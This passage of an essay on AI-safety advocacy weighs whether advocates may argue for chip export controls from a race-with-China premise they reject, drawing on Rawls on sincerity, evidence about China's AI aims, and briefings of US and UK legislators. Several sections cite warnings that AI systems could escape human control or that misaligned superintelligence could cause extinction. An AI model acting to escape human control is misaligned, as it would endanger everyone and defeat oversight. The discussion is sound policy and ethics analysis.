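This objection is hard to dismiss because Mowshowitz himself says that Western buyers would happily take any chips Nvidia can't sell to China. If so, the controls move chips from China to the companies closest to building superintelligence, without reducing the total number. That suits someone who wants America to win, but someone who wants nobody to build superintelligence needs a further argument for the controls, such as the one about enforcing a ban. A participant in another discussion suggested that a bigger lead gives a country room to be more cautious, which is true, but the country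 may also use the lead to go faster.

People who agree that nobody should build superintelligence soon can still disagree about export controls. An advocate who borrows the race argument needs to decide first whether the controls serve her own goal, or she may help bring about a policy that works against it.

### What the speaker has to disclose

On orthonormal's reading, Mowshowitz was arguing from what the political philosopher John Rawls called conjecture in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997). Someone arguing from conjecture starts from what he takes to be another person's basic doctrine and tries to show that person that he can support fair political institutions without giving it up. For example, an unbeliever might tell a believer that God himself sets limits on human liberty, and that religious toleration is one of them. The unbeliever offers this as a reason the believer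 could accept, without asserting it himself. Rawls contrasted conjecture with public justification, in which people argue from premises they accept themselves and think others could reasonably accept.

Rawls required conjecture to be "sincere and not manipulative". Speakers must explain their intentions openly and say that they do not assert the premises they argue from. An advocate who tells an official that chip controls will help America win the AI race would have to add that she doesn't want anyone to win it.

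Rawls's limits on political argument cover constitutional essentials and basic justice, and they bind judges, officials and candidates for office, not private citizens or the media. A blog post about trade rules falls outside them on both counts. But his reason for requiring disclosure applies to almost any subject. Listeners normally assume that a speaker believes her own premises, and only she can tell them if she doesn't.

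If an official could check every step of the argument that the controls would help America win, the speaker's own hopes would be irrelevant. In practice he may have to take the speaker's word on how many chips leak through Malaysia, or whether Nvidia has other buyers. He will also expect an adviser who shares his goal to warn him if a particular control would set America back, and a speaker who would welcome the setback has less reason to do so. These are reasons to want sincerity from the speaker, though Markovits, in *The trouble with being earnest* (2006), asked whether valuing sincerity necessarily improves political deliberation, and warned that straight talk has dangers of its own.

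"The Sincerity of Public Reason" (2011), by the legal scholar Micah J. Schwartzman, argues that citizens and officials owe one another sincere justifications for their political decisions. His earlier article about judges, "Judicial Sincerity" (2008), distinguishes sincerity from candour, which is more demanding. An advocate who recommends chip controls on the grounds that they will help America win is insincere if she thinks that winning would be a catastrophe. If she recommends them because smugglers are breaking the law, and believes this is a good enough reason, she is sincere but not candid, because the official she is advising doesn't know what she fears most.

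In "The Ethics of Reasoning from Conjecture" (2012), Schwartzman defended arguing from premises one does not hold against the charge of insincerity. A speaker who says plainly that she is reasoning from someone else's premise has not misrepresented her own beliefs.

Her listeners may still not believe her. In *Further Thoughts on Talking to the Unreasonable*, Stevens and Clayton discuss a speech that Senator Bernie Sanders gave in 2015 at Liberty, an evangelical Christian university. Sanders made clear that he was a secular Jew, then quoted the New Testament to argue that income inequality was a great moral issue. Stevens and Clayton agree that honest conjecture requires this kind of openness, but they think listeners can still find an open speaker biased, arrogant, insincere or badly informed about their faith. They would rather have people who share the faith make such arguments.

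For chips, this would mean leaving the race argument to people who want America to win. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that the people who care most about the race already spend most of their energy on export controls and barely think about AI safety. A safety advocate could give an official her own reasons for supporting the controls and refer him to one of these people for the race argument, so that she wouldn't have to explain why she used a premise she doesn't hold.

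### When listeners think the speaker wants to win

Mowshowitz's post comes close to meeting Rawls's condition. He says early on that he disagrees with putting the race ahead of human survival. Later he writes that if anyone builds superintelligence before knowing how to align it, everyone dies or humanity loses control of the future. He ends by saying that he would rather discuss how people can keep control, but that his argument is meant to hold even for someone whose only goal is to beat China. He also discloses that he owns shares in Nvidia, whose sales he wants to restrict.

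But the post takes 26 minutes to read, and Mowshowitz summarised it in eight "central points", none of which mentions extinction. One is that America would lose the AI race without a new diffusion rule, and another is that winning means getting to superintelligence. The closest to a warning is a remark that it is not a good idea to build machines smarter than humans without any meaningful regulation. A congressional aide who read only the list could reasonably conclude that Mowshowitz wanted America to go as fast as possible. The disclosure is in the full post, so it is left out when others copy only the list, which ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, carried in a follow-up.

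Alexander's essay is ambiguous in a different way. He wrote it to rebut the claim that safety rules would make America lose the AI race. He estimated that America had ten times as much computing power as China, and that the proposed safety laws would add 1% or 2% to the cost of training a model. That could reduce the size advantage of the best American model over China's best from ten times to about 9.8 times. Chip sales mattered far more. According to projections he took from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, America would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if chip smuggling stopped, ten times as much if it continued, and only about twice as much if the government let Nvidia sell China advanced chips. On these figures, someone who wants America to win should oppose the chip sales and worry little about the safety laws.

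In a footnote, Alexander says that he is accepting the race framework for the purposes of the post, which is about as clear a statement as Rawls could have asked for. But near the end of the essay, he writes that safety advocates "actually want to win the race with China", because they don't want dictators to have superintelligence. He seems to be asserting a premise that he had only borrowed in the footnote. He may believe both that the race is a bad idea and that America should win it if it happens. But he was speaking for a whole movement, and an official who believed him would be wrong about Ruthenis, who would be happy to see American companies fall behind.

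### What else the race argument supports

An official who becomes more convinced that America must win the AI race will apply the idea to other bills too. Sacks has used it to oppose state laws on AI. In January 2026, Fortune quoted him as worrying that "we could lose the AI race" if the states passed 1,200 different laws. The White House's AI plan, titled "Winning the Race", calls for fewer regulations. The International Center for Law & Economics' *The AI Race Isn't Real* places the idea of a race at the centre of this turn against regulation. The AI Now Institute found industry and security figures using the same idea against competition and privacy rules. Defence companies used it to press for more military AI, as Transformer recounts, while the Pentagon's annual request for AI money rose from roughly $800 million to $1.8 billion.

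The race also has no obvious end. According to *The AI Race Isn't Real*, also published by Lawfare, America could win a military race for good only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation until it submitted. An advocate who fears extinction would presumably find all three appalling.

The harm she does by arguing from the premise that America must win the race depends on her audience. Sacks already wanted to win, so Mowshowitz could not have made him want it much more by arguing from that premise. But if even people who fear superintelligence seem to think America must get there first, an undecided senator may conclude that the question is settled and vote against the next safety bill for that reason.

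Against some opponents, though, the argument can make the race a less useful excuse for opposing safety rules. Alexander noticed that some of the loudest people who make that excuse, including Sacks, also want looser export controls, which would shrink America's lead far more than safety rules would. He suspected that they cared more about telling a story about regulation than about China. An advocate can show an official this inconsistency without saying that anyone ought to race. Mowshowitz challenged the link between racing and deregulation more directly, arguing that more work on alignment and security would help America win because people won't use AI they can't trust.

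### Supporting one rule for different reasons

Politicians often pass laws that supporters want for different reasons. Some philosophers think this is legitimate even when the supporters reject one another's reasons, and they call it convergence. Billingham's *Convergence Justifications Within Political Liberalism* defends it against Jonathan Quong, who thinks it makes people manipulate one another. Quong imagines two citizens, Alf and Betty, who support a law on the basis of different religious or philosophical doctrines. Because Alf thinks Betty's doctrine is false, Quong argues, he must also think she has no good reason to accept the law, so he can't sincerely tell her that it is justified to her.

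Billingham replies that a person can have a good reason to do something even if that reason rests on a belief others reject. A Jew who accepts the authority of the Torah has a reason not to eat pork, and a neighbour who doesn't accept its authority can recognise that reason. But Billingham judges what people have reason to accept only after correcting their obvious mistakes and adding any relevant facts they could easily learn. If Betty accepts a law because of something Alf knows to be false, and the law can't be justified to her without that falsehood, Alf manipulates her by supporting the law.

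Suppose an official wants America to win because he assumes that whoever builds superintelligence will control it. An advocate who thinks this is a factual mistake cannot treat it like her neighbour's faith in the Torah. But she may expect that he would still support export controls if she corrected him, because they would make a ban easier to enforce. In that case the controls are justified to him either way, and Billingham's test lets her support them. Rawls would still want her to say that she doesn't share his goal. But if the correction would make him want a different rule, he is voting for something he would reject if he knew what she knows.

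This is likely, because a rule that suits someone who wants to win often needs changes to suit someone who wants everyone to stop.

| Question about the rule | To help America build superintelligence first | To keep anyone from building it soon |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the chips that China can't buy? | American companies | Nobody, or buyers who won't use them to train the most advanced models |
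| Which chips should the government track? | Those that might reach China | All advanced chips, including those in America |
| What should it track? | Where they are | Where they are and what they are doing |
| Should America trade the controls for a treaty that limits both countries? | No, because it would give up the lead | Yes, if both sides can check that the other is complying |

On the first question, Mowshowitz said he would be happy for the government to buy any chips that the controls stopped American companies from selling, then let universities, start-ups or the military use them. This answer mainly serves the goal of winning the AI race.

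In May 2025 members of Congress proposed legislation on location verification, which would let the government confirm where a chip is. The idea came up in comments on the announcement that the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, had shut down. One commenter worried about working with national security officials, because an aggressive attempt to hold back China's AI would damage relations that both countries will need. Another commenter agreed that fear of China can speed up AI development as well as encourage safety, but thought advocates could reduce this risk by attaching the fear to very specific measures, such as location verification. Advocates could present it simply as law enforcement, by saying that chips are a strategic technology, that other countries are breaking America's export rules, and that American law should be respected.

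An advocate can say all of this without mentioning a race to superintelligence or borrowing a premise she rejects. She probably thinks smugglers should obey the law, but she may also want the tags for a purpose the official hasn't considered. Alexander disclosed that purpose, writing that chip tags would be a key technology for monitoring a future international pause and would incidentally make it much easier to end smuggling. The tags he described would let governments track how companies use chips as well as where the chips are. Officials mostly need to know where exported chips have gone to catch smugglers, but to monitor a pause they would also need to know whether a data centre in Texas was training a new model. An official who knows about both purposes can decide whether he wants both, or ask for tags that report only location.

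## Claims of a race with China

When an advocate tells an official that America must beat China to superintelligence, she is also telling him that China is trying to get there first. She can argue from his goal of winning and say openly that she doesn't share it. But she can't excuse a factual claim that way, because he may be relying on her to know whether it is true.

### A newsletter's use of the word "China"

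In August 2023 the Center for AI Safety's newsletter for readers without a technical background reported that "the US and China have been competing for access to these chips for years". It added that China had tried to keep its access in several ways, such as smuggling, buying chips that performed just below the legal limit, and investing in a domestic chip industry. A subscriber who worked on AI safety emailed the Center to object, then published the email online.

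The subscriber asked who "China" was, since smugglers, technology companies and government agencies had each done some of these things and the newsletter made them sound like one actor with one plan. It was Nvidia, an American company, that had designed a chip to stay just under the American limit. The subscriber called the sentence about competition "kind of true", but thought it implied that rivalry within each country mattered little. But Google and Microsoft care more about each other's chips than about Alibaba's, because they compete in the same markets. The subscriber feared that such wording encourages an us-against-them attitude, which makes people think less clearly and overlook agreements that would benefit both sides.

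The Center for AI Safety agreed and rewrote the passage in its *AI Safety Newsletter #19*. The corrected version names Nvidia as the designer of the chip, says only that "other chips have been smuggled into China", and drops the sentence about years of competition. In its reply, the Center said that it tries to avoid a zero-sum view of AI and does not recommend racing with China. A month earlier, its *AISN #15* had welcomed action on generative AI by regulators in both countries as a hopeful sign that the two could eventually coordinate, so the Center was probably not trying to stir up a race.

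Some commenters thought the subscriber had overcorrected by claiming that nations were not yet meaningful players in AI. One replied that the US government cares whether Google or Alibaba has more chips, as its export controls show. Another said that companies benefit their home countries through taxes, jobs and strategic assets, even if nobody nationalises them. These are good reasons to write about competition between countries, but they don't justify blaming "China" for smuggling that the Chinese government may have had nothing to do with. The newsletter's correction made the passage accurate without making it longer.

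### What the Chinese government seems to want

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI its main recommendation. One of its commissioners, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The journalist Garrison Lovely went through the commission's 793-page report and found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in passages recommending that America race to build it, and none supporting Helberg's claim.

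A commenter objected that Lovely had relied on a Chinese plan from 2017, which was weak evidence of what Beijing privately wanted seven years later. Lovely replied that the commission's failure to find evidence was itself quite convincing. But the commission may not have looked very hard, since its report refers several times to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed. The missing evidence is therefore a poor guide to China's intentions. Even so, Helberg had no good reason to sound so sure unless he knew something that the commission left out.

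Transformer's 2026 investigation examined China's aims more closely. Transformer disclosed that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also funds the centre where the article's writer is a resident journalist. Coefficient Giving also funded CSET and RAND, which the article lists among the groups that seem to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking about a race to AGI.

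The article describes China's AI+ Initiative as the country's most comprehensive blueprint for AI. The initiative aims to spread AI through industry, help the economy and cope with demographic change, and never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 mentions general AI only to say that the country will explore its "development paths". The government has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, which Transformer considers necessary for a serious state project to build AGI. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer that the Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now.

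The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI, but their companies have far less money than their American rivals. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that Chinese developers are racing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines. He attributed this partly to government policy and partly to constraints on the industry. One constraint is the shortage of advanced chips, which American export controls are meant to cause. Low spending therefore doesn't show whether China has chosen not to race or is unable to.

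Public documents are limited evidence too. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a paper on how race talk weakens AI regulation, notes that Beijing's internal deliberations are hidden, so scholars have to infer its intentions from public messages and changes to its rules. If the government wanted to surprise its rivals with a superintelligence project, it would leave the project out of its five-year plans. Some evidence does point towards a race. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites the Bank of China's announcement of a trillion-yuan investment in AI and a report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. Both suggest that the government considers AI strategically important, but neither shows that it is trying to build superintelligence first.

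In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They point out that the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race are still missing, and that China is not obviously acting as if it wants to win, "at any rate in public". They also cite an October 2025 news report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. Their wording allows for a secret project and for a change of policy.

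An advocate who cited all three sceptical sources would be relying partly on one researcher, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who calls the race narrative a dangerous fiction. He co-wrote the study behind Transformer's article with the article's writer and Transformer's editor. Rendall and colleagues quote him in support of their conclusion, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes him at length.

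Other analysts do see a serious contest. Zhang (2026) describes Washington and Beijing as competing to control the next generation of AI, including its chips, models, supply chains and standards. The Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* warns that policymakers pay too much attention to chips, cloud computing and models while China builds a position in less visible parts of the industry. The two countries can compete fiercely over all of this without either government trying to build superintelligence. An official who hears only that "China is racing" may take evidence of the wider contest as proof of a race to superintelligence.

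On the evidence available in October 2026, an advocate can honestly say that China wants to be a leader in AI and that some of its companies want to build AGI. She can add that nobody has published good evidence that the Chinese state is racing to superintelligence, though such a race could begin or already be under way in secret. If she says China is racing to superintelligence, she is claiming more than anyone has shown, even if she believes it.

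### People who warned of both rivalry and loss of control

An advocate can also cite rivalry between states without hiding her fear of losing control of AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) names three threats to national security: rival states, terrorists and AI systems that escape human control. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of Scale AI, a company with defence contracts.

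Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivalry could lead people to lose control of AI. A government that fears falling behind might hand AI research over to thousands of AI systems, each generation designing the next. If people started this process at full speed with today's safeguards, Hendrycks and colleagues think losing control would be "highly likely and the default". They worry that officials might accept even a double-digit chance of this because losing to a rival would seem worse. For comparison, they note that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere. A 10% chance would be more than 30,000 times as high.

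"Superintelligence Strategy" opposes a Manhattan Project for superintelligence on the grounds that China would probably notice and resist it. The paper instead proposes deterrence, with each state ready to sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate the world with AI. An official who reads the whole paper will find both a serious concern about competition with China and a fear that nobody will control the resulting AI.

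The abstract of Hendrycks and colleagues' paper warns of conflict between great powers and of terrorists with AI, but never mentions losing control. The executive summary raises it in one sentence, as something that could happen to a state that moves too fast. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* does better, explaining near the start that a state which builds superintelligence will either keep control of it or lose it, and that both outcomes endanger its rivals. But it leaves out how likely Hendrycks and colleagues think a loss of control would be. An official who reads only these summaries will miss most of the warning, much like an aide who reads only Mowshowitz's eight central points.

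Hendrycks and colleagues base their case more on a general theory that states seek power to protect themselves than on evidence about Beijing's plans. They write more confidently that mutual sabotage "already describes the strategic picture". A reader of the newsletter passed on the writer Robert Wright's objection that a rational adversary would already be sabotaging American AI projects if the forecasts were right. No such campaign is visible, which is a reason to state the theory less firmly, although the sabotage might be secret or China might be stealing enough technology to feel safe.

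In January 2025, Wang ran a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post telling President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Two months later, he co-signed the paper's warning that such a race could end in human extinction. He may have believed both messages, but in the advertisement he gave Trump only the one that also suited a defence contractor.

Dario Amodei's position is easier to interpret. According to Transformer, he has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it is allowed to build powerful AI first. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he described a strategy in which allied countries would scale up AI quickly while denying rivals chips. They would offer authoritarian states a share of the benefits in return for becoming liberal democracies, backed by the threat of a superior AI-equipped military. Amodei also names loss of control as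 a danger in his essays. An official who concludes that he wants the democracies to win has understood him correctly, and can see that his company would gain from restrictions on Chinese competitors. His warning is about what would happen if China led, so it could be right whether or not Beijing is already racing.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar argument in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He thought that if America had a healthy lead, it could use some of that lead to get safety right. Rendall and colleagues object that this works only if the American government cares about safety, and they think the present administration has shown little concern for it. Their objection is to his plan rather than his honesty, since he said openly that misalignment was one of his reasons for wanting the lead.

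### Whether effective altruists promoted the race

The commission's call for a Manhattan Project started an argument on the Effective Altruism Forum about whether people in the movement had encouraged this kind of thinking. Oliver Habryka wrote that he had heard much of the policy world around Open Philanthropy had been hawkish on China for years, and that key leaders basically agreed with Aschenbrenner about China. He stressed that this was rumour, gave it about a 50% chance of being true, and invited the people concerned to clarify their views. He was about 80% sure that Anthropic had used the need to beat China as one of its main justifications for building more capable AI.

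Another commenter searched the commission's list of witnesses for effective altruists and found only two testimonies, both from CSET. The commenter skimmed them and thought neither was clearly for or against an arms race. Someone else remembered CSET opposing escalation and doing early research that debunked exaggerated claims about Chinese progress. Habryka answered that export controls were a central example of hawkishness, and that everything he had written about them was motivated by beating China. The other commenter thought the controls were more ambiguous, because they held China back without necessarily speeding America up.

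Commenters also disagreed about how common hawkish views had been among ordinary members. One thought "we need to beat China" had been the mainstream position shortly before ChatGPT's release, and cited an August 2022 essay by Scott Alexander. Alexander had called China the biggest problem with trying to slow AI through regulation, and asked whether readers would prefer superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. Others said this did not match the views of people they knew.

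Transformer cites WIRED reporting that traced the 2022 chip controls to several people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. One of them was Jason Matheny, who had earlier researched existential risk at Oxford. This is evidence that people who worried about existential risk influenced the controls, but it doesn't show that they exaggerated China's ambitions or privately doubted what they said. Nobody produced a private document showing what policy staff believed.

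Habryka guessed that people mostly became hawkish after working in Washington, where they face pressure not to say both that AI will be extremely powerful and that there is no hurry to beat China. Someone who changes her mind under this pressure may sincerely believe her new view, in which case she isn't lying when she repeats it to an official. But the official will overestimate how much evidence her agreement provides. If ten advisers tell him that China is racing, and most of them adopted the view because their colleagues held it, he has much less evidence than ten independent judgements would give him.

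An advocate can also fear misalignment and sincerely want to win the race. One commenter argued that even a 5% chance that alignment is hard would make it wrong to push for a race. Another replied that many hawks consider a superintelligence with the Chinese government's values about as bad as one that nobody controls. On that view, racing makes sense if it lowers the chance of the first by more than it raises the chance of the second. The first commenter found this unreasonable, since China's values presumably include people staying alive and having mostly good experiences. An advocate who holds the hawkish view should tell officials that she considers the two outcomes about equally bad, because her advice depends on that judgement and they may not share it.

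### How talk of a race could start one

Repeating the claim that China is racing could make it true by leading China to race, whereas repeating a claim about bioweapons doesn't make a pathogen easier to build. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned of this early in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They distinguished the dangers of an actual race from those of the race narrative, and argued that these dangers included cutting corners on safety and a greater risk of conflict. They accepted that the narrative reflected real changes in strategy, including China's announcement that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

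Some people who do not oppose military AI share this worry. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) argued that the idea of an AI arms race rests on a mistaken view of the risks and creates significant new ones. The Austrian defence ministry cooperated on a policy analysis by Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, whose subtitle is "The Race That Isn't One".

Ó hÉigeartaigh later went further, writing that the narrative of a race for global dominance "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction" (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*). He argues that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies. He adds that many people promoting the narrative stand to gain from it. Companies have used it to oppose safety rules. For example, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned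 that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI".

A false claim that China is racing could become true. American officials who hear it might speed up AI development and restrict China's access to chips. Chinese officials might then conclude that America is trying to dominate them and start the project the Americans had feared. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes part of this process as already under way, with American controls and Chinese retaliation reinforcing each other in a "snowball effect".

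The evidence that words alone have this effect is thin. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer about a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, held just as the White House released its plan for winning the AI race. A Chinese participant said the plan's first line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails, but this is one person's account. Chinese officials also watch what America does, and Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, which is odd in the middle of a race. The rhetoric also hasn't made cooperation impossible. Transformer noted in 2026 that the two governments were considering official talks on AI, and Axios reported in September that they had agreed to hold them.

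The objection to saying that China is racing is partly about harm and partly about honesty. The claim might make matters worse even if it is true. If it is false when an advocate makes it in 2026, and it helps provoke a Chinese project in 2028, she can't cite that project as proof that she was right.

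## Briefings that told legislators about loss of control

Advocates who lead with bioweapons or China often say that officials would stop listening if they were frank. They expect officials to dismiss talk of uncontrollable machines as science fiction and then ignore them on everything else. Even if they were right, their briefings would be no more honest, though honesty would then lose them much of their influence. Some advocates have told legislators about extinction or loss of control and seen how they react. Their experience is mostly evidence about getting legislators to listen, which is easier than moving the public or passing a law.

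### Wasil's meetings with congressional staff

In May and June 2023, Akash Wasil had 50 to 70 meetings about AI with congressional staff. He had started working on AI policy at the Center for AI Safety that March and had little experience of government. Most of the AI governance people he knew had never spoken to a congressional staffer, and a fairly prominent one told him not to go. He emailed offices anyway and was impressed by how many replied. Wasil, under his forum name Orpheus, and hath discuss the meetings in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*.

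He had half expected staff to laugh at the idea of extinction. Instead, many said they could see how AI might threaten global security, and some admitted they worried about something like Skynet, the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Few had settled views. They wanted someone to explain what a large language model was and asked how to regulate AI without losing to China. They also asked for draft legislation, which he hadn't brought.

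Staffers' interest seldom led to action. A typical staffer was glad someone was thinking about extinction but had no plans to work on it. About one in ten offices was considering introducing an AI bill or playing a large part in someone else's. Wasil judged that only about four staffers both cared a lot about extinction and were well placed to help pass legislation.

Wasil rarely made loss of control his main point, which weakens these meetings as evidence for candour. He told staff that he worked on global security risks from advanced AI, and he cited the Center's one-sentence statement on extinction once it came out. He mentioned loss of control openly, but as part of a longer list of dangers. A staffer who hears that AI might cause extinction can picture an engineered plague as easily as a system that nobody can switch off. Wasil's experience suggests that an advocate in 2023 could mention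 extinction and keep the meeting friendly, but we can infer little from it about how staff would have received half an hour on misalignment. He said he would emphasise misalignment more if he did it again.

Friendliness is also hard to interpret. Wasil warned that staffers have to be kind to visitors and would never tell him he had wasted their time. A commenter who had tried AI policy work in Washington in 2018 thought offices hire many staffers for their skill at pretending to listen. The commenter agreed that people in Washington were unusually open-minded and curious at the time, but thought the Overton window was narrower than Wasil believed. One reason was that people close to the military almost certainly wanted AI for their own purposes. Another commenter thought lobbyists and federal agencies make most policy, with Congress playing a smaller part. Wasil attributed most of the trip's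 value to finding a few allies.

Wasil found that some of the pressure to be tactful came from other AI safety people in Washington, who discouraged "high-directness advocacy". By this he meant trying to tell officials what you believe instead of what they would like to hear. He accepted that some of his colleagues would lose influence if they were completely direct, but the strength of the pressure surprised him.

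In a later review of the dialogue, Wasil wrote that telling officials AI matters for national security had become less useful, since they already knew. He wanted advocates to explain why AI doesn't fit Washington's usual plan for a dangerous new technology, which is to make sure America develops it before its adversaries do. He thinks the main reason is misalignment. An official who has heard only about adversaries will probably follow the usual plan, so security framing may get an advocate a hearing but then lead the official towards a policy the advocate fears.

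### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

ControlAI put extinction in the first sentence of the statement it asked British politicians to support. García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that she gave 140 introductory briefings for the group between September 2024 and February 2026. In 126 she spoke to parliamentarians directly, and in the other 14 only to their staff. About 42% were with members of the House of Commons, 35% with members of the House of Lords, and almost all the rest with members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

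When ControlAI first showed the statement to several MPs and staffers, they all said that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". Advice like this persuades advocates to talk about something milder, but in this case it was wrong. By February 2026 more than 100 parliamentarians had supported the statement.

A public signature is better evidence than a staffer's thanks, since a politician may have to defend it later. But the statement commits its supporters to less than its first sentence suggests. That sentence says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority, which a politician can accept as a fact without sharing their fear. The statement then says that superintelligence would "compromise national and global security". It also calls for binding rules on the most powerful systems, which the government had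 already promised, but it doesn't mention misalignment or a ban.

ControlAI wants a ban on developing superintelligence. García Martínez writes that the group could focus more directly on a ban as parliamentarians came to understand the issue, so an early signature is not evidence that a parliamentarian supports one. In 2023, Leahy and Alfour condemned people who wanted a halt but publicly endorsed something weaker. ControlAI's approach is a milder form of this, because the group calls for a ban on its website, where any politician it approaches can find it.

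In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, lgonza and a co-writer counted 125 supporters by May 2026 and compared the campaign with eight others. They belong to a group that some ControlAI staff founded, and they let ControlAI comment on their draft, both of which they disclosed. Three of the comparisons are especially useful:

| Campaign | What it wanted | Lawmakers who signed | Time taken | Staff working on Parliament |
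|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI (2024) | Binding rules on the most powerful AI | 125 | 16 months | About 3 |
| People's Pledge (2011) | A referendum on the European Union | 87 | About 12 months | 3 to 5 |
| Zero Hour (2020) | A climate and nature law | 246 | About 5.5 years | 1 to 2 |
| The Big Ask (2005) | A climate change law | 412 | 3.5 years | 10 to 20 |

ControlAI gained the support of about 94 legislators a year, compared with 87 for the People's Pledge, 45 for Zero Hour and 118 for the Big Ask. It started with no contacts in Parliament, and its subject was much less familiar. However, 32 of its 125 supporters sat in the devolved legislatures, while the People's Pledge counted only MPs. The Big Ask asked MPs only to sign a parliamentary motion, but Parliament then passed the law the campaign wanted.

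These campaigns don't show how ControlAI would have done with a milder message, because nobody briefed a similar group of politicians on bioweapons alone and counted the signatures. The evidence from Soares's book endorsements has the same gap. Politicians who disliked the word "extinction" may also have declined to meet, and their reasons would mostly go unrecorded.

The 125 signatures also represent fewer than 125 separate tests of the message. According to lgonza, about 48.5% of politicians who were not already supporters signed after a briefing. That rate would produce fewer than 80 signatures from roughly 160 meetings, so dozens of supporters probably signed without a briefing. García Martínez says that recruitment became much easier after the first 40 or 50 signatures, because politicians saw colleagues they trusted taking part. The first ten or so, which she found the hardest to get,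 are therefore the best evidence that frankness can work on a politician who has no such reassurance.

She also credits events outside her control. Sexualised deepfakes made some parliamentarians doubt that existing law was adequate, and visible progress in AI made the subject feel more urgent. Both could have made parliamentarians more open to a briefing on almost any AI danger.

García Martínez advises advocates not to make "arguments others can't repeat". If an advocate changes her message to please one politician, he may compare notes with another. She can follow this advice and still use security framing if she gives everyone the same briefing on pathogens, but not if she tells her allies that the briefing was a way to raise loss of control.

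### Beall's two races

In June 2025 Mark Beall, a former Pentagon AI official, testified before the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, whose members had good reason to prefer arguments about national security. He told them that America was in two AI races. The first is with China for an economic, military and geopolitical edge. He described the second, a race towards superintelligence, as "humanity against time and our own creation".

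He told the committee much of what it wanted to hear about competition with China. He called it a dereliction of duty to let Chinese military researchers buy, steal or download American technology. He urged deregulation, faster use of AI by the armed forces and sales of American AI to allies. But he said the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived", and suggested America might need a treaty. He recommended a narrow dialogue with Beijing on superintelligence, and thought a deal might be possible if each side could verify what the other was doing.

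Beall used the committee's worry about China to introduce a danger that threatens China too. Assuming he does want America to win the commercial and military contest, he did not have to argue from a premise he rejects. He added the danger in a few sentences, which casts doubt on the claim that a short meeting leaves no time for it.

He was less clear about what might go wrong. He said that superintelligent systems "in the wrong hands or without guardrails" could destroy power grids, develop incurable viruses and empty every bank account. Those words cover both misuse and loss of control, and he never explained why developers might fail to control what they had built. He singled out a hostile nation as a worry, which could suggest that superintelligence would be safer in American hands. Near the end he asked the committee to recognise "the ASI [artificial superintelligence] race with China".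 A member who remembered only that phrase would think both races were against China.

Beall's advice for the race for commercial dominance may also make the race to superintelligence worse. Often the same companies are in both, and he did not say how Congress could speed up the first without speeding up the second. Still, a member who listened to everything Beall said had heard that superintelligence could be an existential crisis whichever country built it, and could ask him about the conflict.

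### The closure of the Center for AI Policy

Someone who doubts that candour works could point to the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress about catastrophic AI risks and closed in 2025. Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, wrote under the name Mass_Driver that most politicians would never understand why misaligned superintelligence is dangerous unless people went to Washington to tell them.

The group ran out of money. In posts from May 2025 that García Martínez quotes, Green-Lowe argued that the field spent too little on advocacy. He estimated that three people researched American AI governance for every one who advocated for it, and thought the ratio should be reversed. He counted 299 federal lobbyists at Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon alone.

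Green-Lowe had an interest in this explanation, since his own group needed donations. Donors may instead have thought that his group did the work badly or that others could do it better. But neither explanation implies that legislators refused to listen. Green-Lowe described meeting at least five congressional offices in December 2024 that were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers.

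The closure is better evidence about donors than about Congress. If donors prefer quieter groups, an advocate has a financial reason to be tactful even when officials would accept blunter language. She might then sincerely tell colleagues that "Washington isn't ready" when it is her donors who aren't ready.

### What moves the public

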